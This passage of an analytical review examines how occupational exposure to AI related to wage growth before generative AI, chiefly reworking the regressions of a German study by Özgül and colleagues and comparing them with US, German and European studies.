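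The equation includes the worker's education, but none of the five columns controls for the skill level that her job requires. AI exposure rises with required skill, and pay grew faster in jobs that required more skill, so some of the 0.023 may be due to skill and have no connection with AI.

With the controls of column 5, Özgül and colleagues get similar slopes for men (0.023) and women (0.020). The separate estimates help address a weakness of daily wages, which fall when someone moves to part-time work. Women in Germany make that move more often than men, and men hold most of the jobs with the highest exposure, so exposure could be associated with higher wage growth just because fewer exposed workers cut their hours. If that explained the result, the slope should shrink when men are compared only with other men, but it does not.

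According to the table notes, two significance stars mean a p-value below 0.01, where the p-value is the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true slope were zero. Column 2 has two stars, but its slope of 0.011 with a standard error of 0.005 gives a p-value of about 0.03. The stars evidently follow the looser convention common in economics, in which one, two and three stars stand for p-values below 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. This makes no difference for column 5, whose slope is about seven standard errors from zero, but weaker estimates in the paper are less certain than the notes suggest.

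### How much money is that?

Over seven years, 0.023 comes to about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, although the gap did not build up evenly.

The Deutscher Bundestag document gives the median full-time wage before tax as €2,876 a month at the end of 2012 and €3,401 at the end of 2019, a rise of 18 percent, or 2.4 percent a year, not adjusted for inflation. If one worker earned the median wage in both years, another who started at the same pay in a job one standard deviation more exposed would have earned about €3,480 by the end of 2019. That is €79 a month more, or roughly €950 a year.

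One standard deviation is a large difference in exposure, about the distance from the middle of the ranking to the 79th percentile. Moving from the least to the most exposed occupation would add about 8 percent if the relationship were linear. Exposure also explains little of the difference in wage growth between people. All the terms in column 5 together account for 13 percent of the variation, and baseline wage and exposure alone account for 7 percent.

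Pay did not generally grow faster in high-wage jobs in these years, which makes the positive slope a little more interesting. Pay at the 80th percentile of full-time workers rose by 18 percent, the same as at the median, while pay at the 10th percentile rose by 27 percent.

### Robots and software

Exposure to older technology, unlike exposure to AI, is associated with slower wage growth. In separate regressions for each score, Özgül and colleagues find a slope of −0.043 for robots and −0.019 for software, each with a standard error of 0.004. For the worker on €3,401, one standard deviation more exposure would mean about €143 a month less for robots and €64 less for software. In German records from 2010 to 2017, Engberg and colleagues also find that wages grew faster with AI exposure and more slowly with robot exposure.

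Webb built all three scores in the same way, from a job's overlap with patents. The opposite signs therefore show that the AI score measures something other than how technical a job is. If all three scores measured only that, and technical jobs had rising pay, all three slopes would be positive.

Required skill could still explain this pattern. It rises with AI exposure but falls with exposure to robots and software, and none of these regressions controls for it. If pay grew faster in demanding jobs for any reason, the slope would tend to be positive for AI and negative for robots and software. The regressions for robots and software also lack the controls for broad occupation group and the other technology scores, so −0.043 is not exactly comparable with AI's 0.023.

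### Did exposed workers leave good jobs more often?

Wage growth can look strong if workers harmed by a technology drop out of the sample. Özgül and colleagues therefore repeat the five regressions, using as the outcome whether someone with a regular job in 2012 was unemployed or in a marginal job (a "mini-job" with very low monthly pay) in 2019.

With no controls, one standard deviation more exposure raises the probability of such a move by 0.5 percentage points. Controlling for worker and firm characteristics reduces the figure to 0.1 percentage points, and in the fullest version the researchers put it below 0.01. They acknowledge that the direction fits with AI replacing workers, but consider the link too weak to matter.

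It is unclear how much job loss this test could have found. Its regressions have the same number of observations as those for wage growth, 3,358,470 in the first column. The wage growth regressions can only include people with a wage in 2019, so if both sets use the same people, the sample excludes most of those who lost their jobs, and the test mainly picks up moves into marginal work. The note under the table also describes the outcome as a move from unemployment in 2012 to employment in 2019. This is probably a mistake, because the methods section and the discussion both treat the outcome as job loss.

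### Does this mean that AI helped workers?

Exposed workers' pay grew faster, and they rarely left for worse jobs. Özgül and colleagues take this as a sign that AI probably made these workers more productive. If AI had mostly replaced people, exposed workers should have had slower wage growth and more job losses. This argument depends on two assumptions.

The first assumption is that wages follow productivity. The researchers call this crucial and note that economists dispute it, especially for countries where institutions strongly influence pay. Germany is one of them. Under a collective agreement, an engineer whose output jumps may get the same rise as her colleagues. The national minimum wage, introduced in 2015, also raised some pay by law. Both would make the measured slope smaller than the true difference in productivity, since agreements even out pay within an industry and the minimum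 wage helped low-paid jobs, which tend to be less exposed. So wages may well not follow productivity exactly, but that wouldn't undermine the positive result.

The second assumption, that workers in exposed jobs used AI more, is weaker. It rests mainly on evidence from job advertisements, and only about 6 percent of German firms used AI in 2019. The share of workers whose employer used AI might have been 10 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of exposure, though that seems generous. If only workers at firms that used AI gained, an average gain of 2.3 percent would mean that each of them gained about 23 percent, which is more than the median wage rose over the seven years.

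AI seems unlikely to account for most of the estimate, because few employers had it. Gains might still have spread beyond those employers, for example if companies planning to adopt AI bid up the pay of specialists everywhere. A shortage of engineers and technicians would also produce faster pay growth and few exits.

Records of who used AI, and when, would help answer this question more than another control variable would. Researchers in other parts of the same programme are collecting some of these records. According to ROA, its researchers are running controlled field studies of AI applications in three large German companies, where they can measure the effect on employees directly.

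## Did the German link change sign with the skill a job requires?

The link probably did not change sign with the skill a job requires. Özgül and colleagues let the link between AI exposure and wage growth differ between four levels of required skill, and it was positive at every level in the three versions with the most controls. In the fullest version, one standard deviation more exposure went with 1.6 percentage points more wage growth over seven years in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs, but only 0.2 points more in skilled jobs, where most Germans work. All four slopes are smaller than the average result of 2.3 points, and the published numbers are not enough to show that any of them differs from zero.

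### The equation with four skill levels

The equation adds terms for the level of the job a worker held in 2012. Let D₂ be 1 if that job was skilled and 0 otherwise, and let D₃ and D₄ do the same for complex and highly complex jobs. Unskilled and semi-skilled jobs ("unskilled" from here on) are the reference group. Then

wage growth = α + β × E + s₂ × D₂ + s₃ × D₃ + s₄ × D₄ + ψ₂ × (E × D₂) + ψ₃ × (E × D₃) + ψ₄ × (E × D₄) + controls + ε

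As in the example of shop and office jobs, β is the slope for the reference group, here unskilled jobs. Each ψ (psi) is an interaction coefficient, which measures how much the slope at another skill level differs from β. Each s is a skill premium, the extra wage growth at that skill level compared with unskilled jobs when exposure is average.

The five columns add controls in the same order as for the average result. From column 2 on, they also control for how routine the occupation's tasks are. These are the estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

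| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI exposure (β) | 0.047 (0.016) | 0.030 (0.017) | 0.048 (0.017) | 0.034 (0.011) | 0.016 (0.009) |
| Skilled (s₂) | 0.044 (0.016) | 0.053 (0.013) | 0.032 (0.011) | 0.037 (0.006) | 0.030 (0.005) |
| Complex (s₃) | 0.107 (0.018) | 0.117 (0.014) | 0.068 (0.013) | 0.079 (0.008) | 0.068 (0.007) |
| Highly complex (s₄) | 0.165 (0.035) | 0.146 (0.021) | 0.085 (0.024) | 0.103 (0.017) | 0.100 (0.014) |
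| Exposure × skilled (ψ₂) | −0.034 (0.017) | −0.036 (0.015) | −0.041 (0.014) | −0.024 (0.009) | −0.014 (0.006) |
| Exposure × complex (ψ₃) | −0.034 (0.018) | −0.029 (0.016) | −0.036 (0.015) | −0.018 (0.009) | −0.006 (0.008) |
| Exposure × highly complex (ψ₄) | −0.049 (0.033) | −0.032 (0.021) | −0.037 (0.020) | −0.024 (0.014) | −0.010 (0.011) |
| Share of variation explained | 7.8% | 11.3% | 11.4% | 12.9% | 13.1% |

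Skill and routineness help little in predicting an individual worker's wage growth. Adding them to the other controls in column 5 raises the share of variation explained from 12.9 to 13.1 percent.

### From coefficients to slopes

The slope for each skill level is the exposure coefficient plus that level's interaction coefficient. For skilled jobs in column 5, for example, the slope is 0.016 − 0.014 = 0.002.

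| Slope | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.016 |
| Skilled | 0.013 | −0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Complex | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Highly complex | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

All the interaction coefficients are negative, so the slope is lower at every other skill level than for unskilled jobs, but most of the slopes are still positive. In column 5, the slope is 0.016 for unskilled jobs and 0.006 for highly complex ones. In column 2, the slope for skilled jobs is negative (0.030 − 0.036 = −0.006) because the interaction coefficient is larger in size than the exposure coefficient.

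Three of the twenty slopes are negative, all in the two columns that leave out exposure to robots and software. In column 1, the slope goes from 0.047 in unskilled jobs to −0.002 in highly complex ones, but the second estimate is too imprecise to establish a change of sign. Each detailed occupation belongs to a single skill level, and column 1 controls only for the baseline wage, so its slopes for the four levels are nearly independent estimates. The standard error for highly complex jobs is therefore about 0.029 (the square root of 0.033² − 0.016²), and any slope from about −0.06 to +0.06 fits the data.

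### How certain are the slopes?

In column 5, the exposure coefficient for unskilled jobs has a standard error of 0.009, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.002 to 0.034. The estimate has one star in the study, but its p-value is about 0.08.

The other slopes are sums of two estimates, and Özgül and colleagues give no standard errors for the sums. To calculate one, a reader would need the covariance of the two estimates, which measures how far they move together from one random sample to another:

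variance of the slope = (standard error of β)² + (standard error of ψ)² + 2 × covariance

The covariance is probably negative. If the unskilled slope comes out too high by chance, the gap between it and the other slopes comes out too negative, and the two errors partly cancel in the sum. The study doesn't report the covariance, but its size has limits. If the errors cancel as fully as they can, the standard error of the sum is the difference between the two standard errors. If they always reinforce each other, it is their total. For column 5 this gives:

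| | Slope | Smallest possible standard error | Largest possible standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Complex | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| Highly complex | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.020 |

The slope for skilled jobs is not statistically distinguishable from zero, whatever the covariance is. The slopes for complex and highly complex jobs could be clearly positive or statistically indistinguishable from zero, depending on the covariance. The researchers could find out by running the same regression with a different reference group, such as highly complex jobs. The exposure coefficient would then be the slope for those jobs, with its own standard error.

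Papers often leave this out. The political scientist Matt Golder and his co-authors surveyed articles with interaction terms published in three leading political science journals from 1998 to 2002. Only 22 percent gave a measure of uncertainty for the slope at any nonzero value of the other variable.

Only skilled jobs have a slope that differs from the unskilled slope by at least two standard errors in all five columns. In column 5 the difference is −0.014, and values from −0.026 to −0.002 fit the data. The column 5 differences for complex and highly complex jobs are smaller than their standard errors.

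Precision also depends on how much exposure varies within each skill level. In *How Much Should We Trust Estimates from Multiplicative Interaction Models?*, Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2018) explain that if a group has few observations, or exposure hardly varies within it, the estimate of its slope depends more on the assumed form of the equation than on the data. They replicated 46 published interaction effects and found that many had this problem or wrongly assumed that the slope changes in a straight line. The German study avoids the straight-line assumption because each skill level has its own term. Too little variation is a greater risk for the study, particularly in unskilled jobs, where few occupations are highly exposed.

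### Skill mattered more than exposure

The skill premiums are much larger than the exposure slopes. In column 5, at average exposure, pay grew 3.0 percentage points faster in skilled jobs than in unskilled ones, 6.8 points faster in complex jobs and 10.0 points faster in highly complex jobs. These comparisons control for the worker's own education, starting pay and firm.

The estimates imply the following wage growth from 2012 to 2019, in percentage points compared with an unskilled job of average exposure:

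| | One standard deviation below average exposure | Average exposure | One standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | −1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Skilled | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Complex | 5.8 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Highly complex | 9.4 | 10.0 | 10.6 |

An unskilled job would need to be more than six standard deviations above average exposure to match the wage growth of an average highly complex job. The least and most exposed occupations are only about three and a half standard deviations apart.

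The premiums compare jobs with the same exposure, so they aren't evidence about AI. The gap between highly complex and unskilled jobs is 11 points at low exposure and 9 points at high exposure, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why all four slopes are below the average result

The average slope is 0.023 with the controls of column 5. When the equation also includes required skill and routineness, the highest of the four slopes is 0.016, so the average link must have shrunk.

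How much the link shrank depends on how many people work at each skill level. IAB's *Sozialversicherungspflichtig Beschäftigte nach dem Anforderungsniveau des ausgeübten Berufs* (2014), a chart of German employees by required skill, shows 58 percent in skilled jobs in June 2013 and 14 percent at each of the other levels. Weighted by these shares, the column 5 slopes average about 0.006, roughly a quarter of 0.023. This is a rough calculation because the chart includes part-time workers and a regression doesn't weight groups simply by their size. But any sensible method would give skilled jobs a large weight, and their slope is nearly zero.

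The likely explanation is that the original equation did not control for required skill, so it also compared jobs at different skill levels within the same broad field, such as a helper's job and an engineer's. Its estimate for exposure therefore included some of the faster pay growth in the more demanding jobs, which the new equation attributes to skill.

It is unclear how much of the fall comes from skill and how much from routineness. Column 1, which adds skill but not routineness, suggests that skill accounts for some of it, since its slopes average about 0.016 with the same weights, compared with 0.023 before.

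The researchers write that observable characteristics "barely influence" the link between exposure and wage growth. That is a fair description of the controls in the original equation, but not of required skill and routineness. For comparing jobs that differ in exposure but require similar skills, about 0.6 percentage points over seven years is a better estimate of the average link than 2.3. Controlling for skill would remove part of AI's effect if AI itself caused pay to rise faster in demanding jobs, but there is little reason to think AI had such a broad influence in Germany before 2019.

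### When did the slopes appear?

Özgül and colleagues also estimate column 5 separately for wage growth from 2012 to each later year. The slopes are:

| Growth from 2012 to | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Skilled | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Complex | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
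| Highly complex | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

More than half of the slope for unskilled jobs had appeared after one year, and nearly all of it after two. The slope was three standard errors from zero in 2013 and fewer in 2019. AI spread through German firms mostly after 2014, so if it had caused the faster growth in exposed unskilled jobs, the slope should have kept rising. The national minimum wage may have hidden some later increase in the slope by raising pay in less exposed jobs from 2015. Even so, AI is unlikely to explain a gap that had opened by June 2013.

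The slope for complex jobs grew more gradually, which fits better with a technology that was spreading. This is weak evidence because the slope is so uncertain.

### The abstract and the text disagree

Özgül and colleagues write in their abstract that wage growth premiums at the lowest and highest skill levels "appear unrelated to AI susceptibility". In the main text, however, they infer that exposure is positively related to wage growth "regardless of the required skill levels of jobs". These statements conflict for jobs at the lowest and highest skill levels.

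If "premiums" means the exposure slopes, the abstract matches the estimates poorly. The lowest skill level has the largest slope in every column, more than two standard errors from zero in columns 1, 3 and 4. In column 5, neither the lowest nor the highest level has a slope clearly different from zero, but the slope closest to zero is for skilled jobs, which the abstract leaves out.

The researchers may have meant the skill premiums instead. The passage's heading describes the wage premium of high skills as "(still) unrelated to AI", and the interaction for highly complex jobs is less than two standard errors from zero in every column. But this reading makes no sense for the lowest level, which is the reference group and has no premium of its own.

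The text correctly reports that the estimated slopes are all positive in the better-controlled versions, but it goes too far in treating them as established. *AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025) cites the study more cautiously, as finding little variation by skill, although its own data on local demand for AI skills from 2017 to 2023 show gains for experts and small losses for other workers.

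### Education gives no clear link either

Özgül and colleagues repeat the analysis with the worker's own education in place of the skill the job requires. They divide workers into low, medium and high education, which apparently correspond to no vocational degree, an apprenticeship and a university degree. From column 2 on, they still control for required skill and routineness.

In column 5 the slope is 0.002 for low education, 0.009 for medium and −0.001 for high. The exposure coefficient and the interactions are all less than two standard errors from zero in all five columns. The researchers say that their conclusions do not change. These estimates are consistent with their conclusion that exposure doesn't help more skilled workers the most, but they don't support the claim of a positive link at every level, because the slope for the highly educated is slightly negative in four of the five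 columns. All three slopes are small, which fits the average of about 0.006 calculated above.

Education and required skill overlap less than one might expect. IAB's *Anforderungsniveau der Tätigkeiten nach Berufsabschluss der Beschäftigten* (2021), a chart of required skill by qualification, gives these shares for 2020:

| Worker's qualification | Unskilled job | Skilled job | Complex job | Highly complex job |
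|---|---|---|---|---|
| No completed vocational training | 33% | 58% | 5% | 4% |
| Completed vocational training | 13% | 71% | 11% | 5% |
| Master craftsman or technician | 5% | 47% | 34% | 14% |
| University degree | 3% | 23% | 22% | 52% |

Most people without vocational training work in skilled jobs, and almost half of graduates work in jobs below the highest skill level. If the slope depended only on the skill a job requires, the column 5 estimates would imply a slope of about 0.007 for people without training and 0.006 for graduates. An analysis by education could therefore show no difference even if the slopes differ by required skill.

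### Men and women

The slopes in column 5 are also small when the researchers estimate them separately by sex:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Skilled | −0.002 | 0.005 |
| Complex | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Highly complex | 0.003 | 0.009 |

The slope for unskilled jobs, 0.016 across all workers, seems to come mostly from women. It is 0.023 among women (standard error 0.012) and 0.004 among men (standard error 0.010), so the difference could be chance. Among men, the point estimates go from positive to slightly negative and back to positive as skill rises, but no interaction is as large as two standard errors, so these estimates don't show that the link changes sign.

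Men's average slope was 0.023 before accounting for skill and routineness, but none of the four slopes exceeds 0.008 afterwards. The average link therefore depends on differences between skill levels even more for men than for all workers.

Separate estimates for men and women also help explain the large unskilled slope in column 1, which is 0.047 for everyone but only 0.020 for men and 0.021 for women. A combined slope can be higher than both if one group has more exposure and, for other reasons, faster wage growth. For example, unskilled men may tend to work at machines and get larger pay rises than unskilled women who clean offices. Column 1 does not control for gender, so this gap would look like an effect of exposure, and it may account for more than half of the unskilled slope.

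### Routine and non-routine jobs

To test the theory of routine-biased technical change, Özgül and colleagues replace the four skill levels in the equation with five task types. The types come from *Berufliche Tasks auf dem deutschen Arbeitsmarkt* (Dengler, Matthes and Paulus, 2014), which uses the German employment agency's expert database of what each occupation normally requires. That paper counts a task as routine if a computer or a programmable machine could in principle do it.

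An occupation's main task type is a coarse measure. Dengler and colleagues note that managers need strong analytical skills but spend a smaller share of their work on analysis than researchers do, because they have many other tasks. The German wage study also measures task types at the three-digit level of the occupational code, while the fifth digit gives the required skill. A helper and an engineer in the same three-digit field therefore get the same task type, even if one does routine work and the other does not.

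The study is unclear about how the measure enters the regression. The methods section describes each occupation's main type, but the notes to the results refer to standardised measures, which would give the coefficients a different meaning. The descriptive statistics support the first version, since each task variable has exactly the spread of a yes-or-no variable. The researchers also add up the coefficients as if each job had one type.

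With jobs whose main tasks are cognitive and routine as the reference group, the slopes in column 5 are:

| Main task type | Examples | All workers | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, routine | Bookkeeping, measuring | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| Analytical, non-routine | Research, planning, design | 0.015 | −0.008 | 0.037 |
| Interactive, non-routine | Negotiating, teaching, selling | 0.014 | −0.005 | 0.036 |
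| Manual, routine | Operating machines | 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| Manual, non-routine | Repairs, serving guests | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.036 |

The slope is largest in cognitive routine work, where it is about two and a half standard errors from zero. In analytical work it is 0.012 lower, with a standard error of 0.004. This difference is at least two standard errors from zero in all five columns and is about the same for men (0.013) as for women (0.010). The three differences for interactive and manual work are less stable. In column 4, for example, none is larger than its standard error.

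At average exposure to AI, wages still grew 1.1 percentage points faster in analytical jobs than in cognitive routine jobs. That lead disappeared at one standard deviation above average exposure.

The sizes of these slopes are harder to trust than the differences between them. According to the notes, the regressions by task type and by skill both control for skill and routineness, so their slopes should have similar averages. For men, both averages are close to zero. For women, the slopes are between 0.036 and 0.047 by task type but between 0.005 and 0.023 by skill. These ranges don't overlap, so the averages can't match however the levels are weighted. Özgül and colleagues do not discuss the mismatch. Perhaps the regression by task type also lets the slope vary with skill, without showing those terms. The 0.027 would then apply only to unskilled jobs in cognitive routine work. A possible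 sign of this is that the standard error of the exposure coefficient rises from 0.006 to 0.013 when the skill control enters in column 2.

### How do the two theories fare?

Unskilled jobs have the largest slope in every column, whereas the theory of skill-biased technical change predicts that the slope rises with required skill. The estimates don't completely rule out that pattern. In column 5, the slope for highly complex jobs could be anywhere from 0.032 below the unskilled slope to 0.012 above it, so it is unlikely to be much larger than the unskilled slope, though it's possible that it is slightly larger. Above the unskilled level, the estimates are higher for complex and highly complex jobs than for skilled ones, as the theory predicts, but the study gives no standard errors for these differences.

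The skill premiums resemble what the theory predicts for technology in general. Pay grew fastest in the most demanding jobs, but this result is for jobs with average AI exposure, and many things besides technology could have caused it.

The theory of routine-biased technical change fits these results less well. It predicts a higher slope in analytical and interactive work than in routine work, but the estimated slope in analytical work is lower than in routine work in every version. That gap is the firmest difference between groups in the German study. Özgül and colleagues suggest that routineness may matter less for AI than whether a task has plenty of data, clear goals and room for error. Bookkeeping and measurement mostly have plenty of data and clear goals, although bookkeeping leaves little room for error.

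## What do other studies of the years before generative AI find?

Studies that follow individual workers mostly find faster wage growth in jobs exposed to AI, as Özgul and colleagues do. Studies that compare the average pay of occupations mostly find no link. Several studies find that the most skilled workers did better from exposure than the least skilled, but one finds that professionals lost while clerical and sales workers gained.

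### German workers from 2010 to 2017

Engberg and colleagues come closest to repeating the German study with a different score. They use a 2 percent sample of the same social security records, limited to full-time workers aged 20 to 60, and a score that tracks AI's progress in the abilities a job needs. Their first equation relates the change in a worker's log daily wage from 2010 to 2017 to the exposure of her occupation in 2017. It controls for education, experience, industry and region, and for an estimate of how much she tends to earn wherever she works.

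They estimate it in three versions. The second compares workers within the same plant, and the third also compares them within the same narrow group of occupations. Standard errors are in brackets:

| | Basic controls | Same plant | Same plant and occupation group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | 0.035 (0.009) | 0.050 (0.015) | 0.030 (0.014) |
| Robot exposure | −0.016 (0.006) | −0.020 (0.009) | −0.031 (0.015) |
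| Workers | 136,296 | 76,324 | 76,322 |

These slopes are per unit of the exposure index, so their size is not comparable with the 0.023 per standard deviation in the other German study. The second version has fewer workers because a comparison within a plant needs at least two sampled workers there, and in a 2 percent sample, mostly large plants have that many.

The third version is the most useful because it compares workers within narrow occupation groups, who mostly need similar skills. Engineers and engineering technicians, for example, are in separate groups. Skill matters here because the average link in the other German study shrank to about a quarter of its size once the equation included required skill and routineness. In the third version the link remains, but it is imprecise, and any slope from about 0.003 to 0.057 fits the data. When Engberg and colleagues use average yearly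 wage growth instead, which gives them 197,547 workers, the slope in this version is 0.0027 a year with a standard error of 0.0023, so it could well be zero.

They also check whether the gains come from people moving to better jobs, by keeping only wage growth within the same occupation and plant. The sample hardly shrinks, so this probably drops only the years in which people moved, not everyone who ever moved. With basic controls, the yearly AI slope barely changes, from 0.0041 to 0.0038, so job changes do not explain it. The robot slope shrinks from −0.0020 to −0.0005, so most of the pay penalty for robot exposure seems to arise when workers change jobs.

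### Following pay as exposure rises

Because their score changes every year, Engberg and colleagues can also ask whether a worker's pay rises more when her occupation's exposure rises more. The equation is

log wage in year t = β × exposure in year t + worker + plant + occupation + year + controls

The four terms after exposure are fixed effects. They remove the influence of anything constant about the person, the plant or the occupation, and of anything that affected all workers equally in a given year. The estimate is therefore not higher just because exposed workers are clever or their occupations are well paid.

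β lies between 0.008 and 0.017 across six versions of the estimate. If one occupation's exposure rises by one unit more than another's, its pay rises by roughly 1 percent more. The estimate stays positive when the sample includes only people who stayed in the same occupation and plant.

This design improves on a single comparison of growth rates, but by less than it appears to. The index adds up AI's progress over time, and occupations gain exposure at different rates depending on the abilities they need. An occupation that gains exposure quickly in one year probably gains it quickly in the next, so the equation still largely compares occupations' pay trends. A lasting shortage of programmers could still make β positive.

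The standard errors, from 0.002 to 0.004, may also be too small. The 2.4 million observations share at most 2,920 different values of exposure, one for each of 365 occupations in each of eight years, and Engberg and colleagues do not mention clustering these standard errors by occupation. In their first equation, clustering roughly doubled the standard errors in two of the three versions. If it did the same here, the largest of the six estimates would still differ clearly from zero, but the smallest would not.

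Engberg and colleagues also split the index into kinds of AI. Strategy games such as chess and Go have the largest coefficient, about 0.09, although it is not statistically significant. Image recognition and translation come next, and only video games have a negative coefficient. The result for strategy games is odd because hardly anyone's job resembles playing them. The separate scores may mostly identify the same sort of occupation, one that relies on reasoning and whose pay was rising for whatever reason.

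These figures come from the 2023 working paper. Engberg and colleagues' 2025 article in *Research Policy* still reports a positive association that differs between occupational groups.

### Yearly pay changes in the United States

*How Are Patented AI, Software and Robot Technologies Related to Wage Changes* uses a US household survey to track changes in the same people's hourly pay from one year to the next. It measures exposure with Webb's patent scores, as the German study of 2012 to 2019 does. From 2016 to 2021, each additional standard deviation of AI exposure was associated with annual wage growth 2.7 percentage points higher. For software and robot exposure, growth was 3.3 and 2.5 points lower, respectively.

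The link between AI exposure and wage growth was stronger than in 2011 to 2015, and excluding the pandemic years hardly changed it. It appeared in services but not clearly in manufacturing, and was similar for men and women. It disappeared for people who changed occupation. Unlike the German average, this estimate controls for the education an occupation normally requires and for how routine its tasks are, so required skill is a less likely explanation for the link.

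The size of the American gap is hard to believe. If it lasted for seven years, pay in the more exposed job would end up about 20 percent ahead, at a time when few firms used AI. The average slope in Germany was roughly an eighth as large, at about 0.3 points a year.

Errors in the survey might explain part of it. The equation compares people who reported the same pay in the first year. Suppose a statistician and a cook both report $30 an hour, but statisticians typically earn $45 and cooks $18. The statistician probably reported too little or had a bad year, and the cook probably reported too much or had a good one. Next year's answers will tend to show a rise for the statistician and a fall for the cook, even if neither one's usual pay has changed. AI exposure is high in well-paid jobs and robot exposure is high in badly paid ones, so this would produce a positive slope for AI and a negative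 one for robots. Fossen and colleagues also control for each occupation's average pay, which should remove much of the problem. But the signs depend on the controls. Without any, wage growth has a weak negative correlation with AI exposure and weak positive ones with the other two. German employers report pay to the authorities, so such errors should matter less there.

Webb had expected the opposite result. Higher robot and software scores were associated with lower pay between 1980 and 2010, and he assumed that AI would follow the same pattern. Since the best-paid jobs are the most exposed to AI, he predicted that pay at the top would fall relative to pay at the bottom. Fossen and colleagues point out that their positive slope contradicts his assumption, at least for AI's early years.

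Whether AI exposure is linked to faster or slower wage growth also depends on the exposure score. *New Digital Technologies and Heterogeneous Wage and Employment Dynamics in the United States* (Fossen and Sorgner, 2022) used the same survey for 2011 to 2018 with four other scores. In this earlier US work, higher average suitability for machine learning was associated with slower wage growth, while a higher Felten score and a wider spread of suitability were associated with better outcomes. The fourth score, an older estimate of the chance that computers could take over an occupation, was also associated with slower wage growth. Workers with high scores on this fourth measure or on average suitability were more likely to change occupation or leave work.

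The slopes for Webb's score and for a rating of suitability for machine learning have opposite signs, which is unexpected because Webb's AI patents are largely about machine learning. Fossen and colleagues say the reason is unclear, but suggest that other kinds of AI may have raised productivity enough to outweigh the losses.

### Local demand for AI skills

While the studies so far measure what AI could do, Storm and colleagues measure how often employers asked for AI skills, using 7.7 million German online job advertisements from 2017 to 2023. They calculate the share of advertisements requiring AI skills in each of 131 occupations within each of 141 commuting zones. The share averaged 0.6 percent across workers. Hardly any of these skills concerned generative AI, so the study belongs with the earlier period even though its data run to 2023.

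Storm and colleagues link these shares to the annual earnings of individual workers. Employers who want AI skills may be drawn to zones where programmers are already low-paid or plentiful, so comparing local demand with earnings may not show how demand affects earnings. They therefore predict each zone's demand from demand for the same occupation in all the other zones. A rise in Munich's demand for accountants with AI skills then counts only to the extent that demand for such accountants also rose in the rest of Germany.

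In four versions of this analysis, a doubling of the share was associated with 0.7 to 0.8 percent higher earnings. In the fifth, Storm and colleagues let each broad occupation have its own earnings trend, and the gain fell to essentially zero (0.01 percent, with a standard error of 0.02).

They had good reason to prefer the fifth version, because they had checked whether earnings from 2012 to 2016 were related to demand for AI skills five years later. Later demand can't have raised earlier pay, so there should be no link. They found one, but it disappeared when they allowed for occupational trends. Pay was already moving differently in the occupations where employers later wanted AI skills.

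This is a serious problem for the positive averages in other German studies, which compare pay growth between occupations. It may not invalidate them, because a doubling from 0.6 to 1.2 percent of advertisements is a small change and misses most people who only use AI. But the check shows a kind of error that exposure studies can make and that most of them do not test for.

### The average pay of whole occupations

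Several studies analyze occupations instead of individual people. *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe* (Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues, 2024) covers 16 European countries from 2011 to 2019. It divides each country's workers into groups, such as clerks in manufacturing, and measures whether each group moved up or down the country's wage ranking, which runs from 1 to 100.

More exposed cells hardly moved in the wage ranking. With Webb's score, a cell 25 places higher in the exposure ranking rose by 0.03 places in the wage ranking, with a standard error several times larger. With the Felten score, it fell by 0.3 places, which is only weak evidence of a decline. The two scores have a correlation of just 0.20 across occupations, so these are nearly two separate tests.

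The same 25-place difference in exposure did go with a larger share of employment, by 2.6 percent using Webb's score and 4.3 percent using Felten's. If employers wanted more workers in exposed occupations, they might also have raised pay, and Albanesi and colleagues offer several explanations for why this did not show up. Unions in Europe keep relative wages rigid, so firms may adjust by hiring. More people may have trained for these jobs, although enrolment in science and technology courses gives little sign of that. The wage data are also crude. The survey records only which tenth of the distribution a worker's pay falls in, and an occupation whose pay rises by 3 percent without overtaking another does not move in the ranking.

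The OECD's *What impact has AI had on wage inequality?* summarises a study by Alexandre Georgieff (2024) that looks at actual wage growth rather than ranks. The study covers 36 occupations in 19 countries between 2014 and 2018 and measures exposure with a version of the Felten score. Georgieff finds no association between an occupation's exposure and its wage growth. Wages grew fastest in low-paid jobs, mainly because governments raised minimum wages. Real pay rose by 11.6 percent for assemblers and 5 percent for business professionals, who are among the most exposed.

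In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo (2022) studied US job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. According to Engberg and colleagues, exposed employers changed the skills they asked for and posted fewer vacancies for jobs that do not involve AI, but exposure had no effect on occupations' wages. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2019) are the exception among studies of this kind. According to Albanesi and colleagues, they found a small increase in wages in exposed US occupations and no change in employment.

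### Do worker-level and occupation-level studies differ?

Worker-level studies tend to find a positive link between AI exposure and wage growth more often than occupation-level studies do, though there are exceptions in both groups. Three of the worker-level studies, counting the one by Özgul and colleagues, find a positive link on average. Storm and colleagues find no link, and Fossen and Sorgner's result depends on which exposure score they use. Three of the four occupation-level studies find no link.

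New hires are one possible reason. If 100 workers on €4,000 a month all get a 2 percent rise and employers then hire five beginners on €2,800, the occupation's average pay rises by only 0.5 percent. Exposed occupations in Europe did grow, so new hires could have hidden a real gain in wages. But Albanesi and colleagues checked for such an effect using workers' age, education and gender, and found no evidence that it concealed a link with wages.

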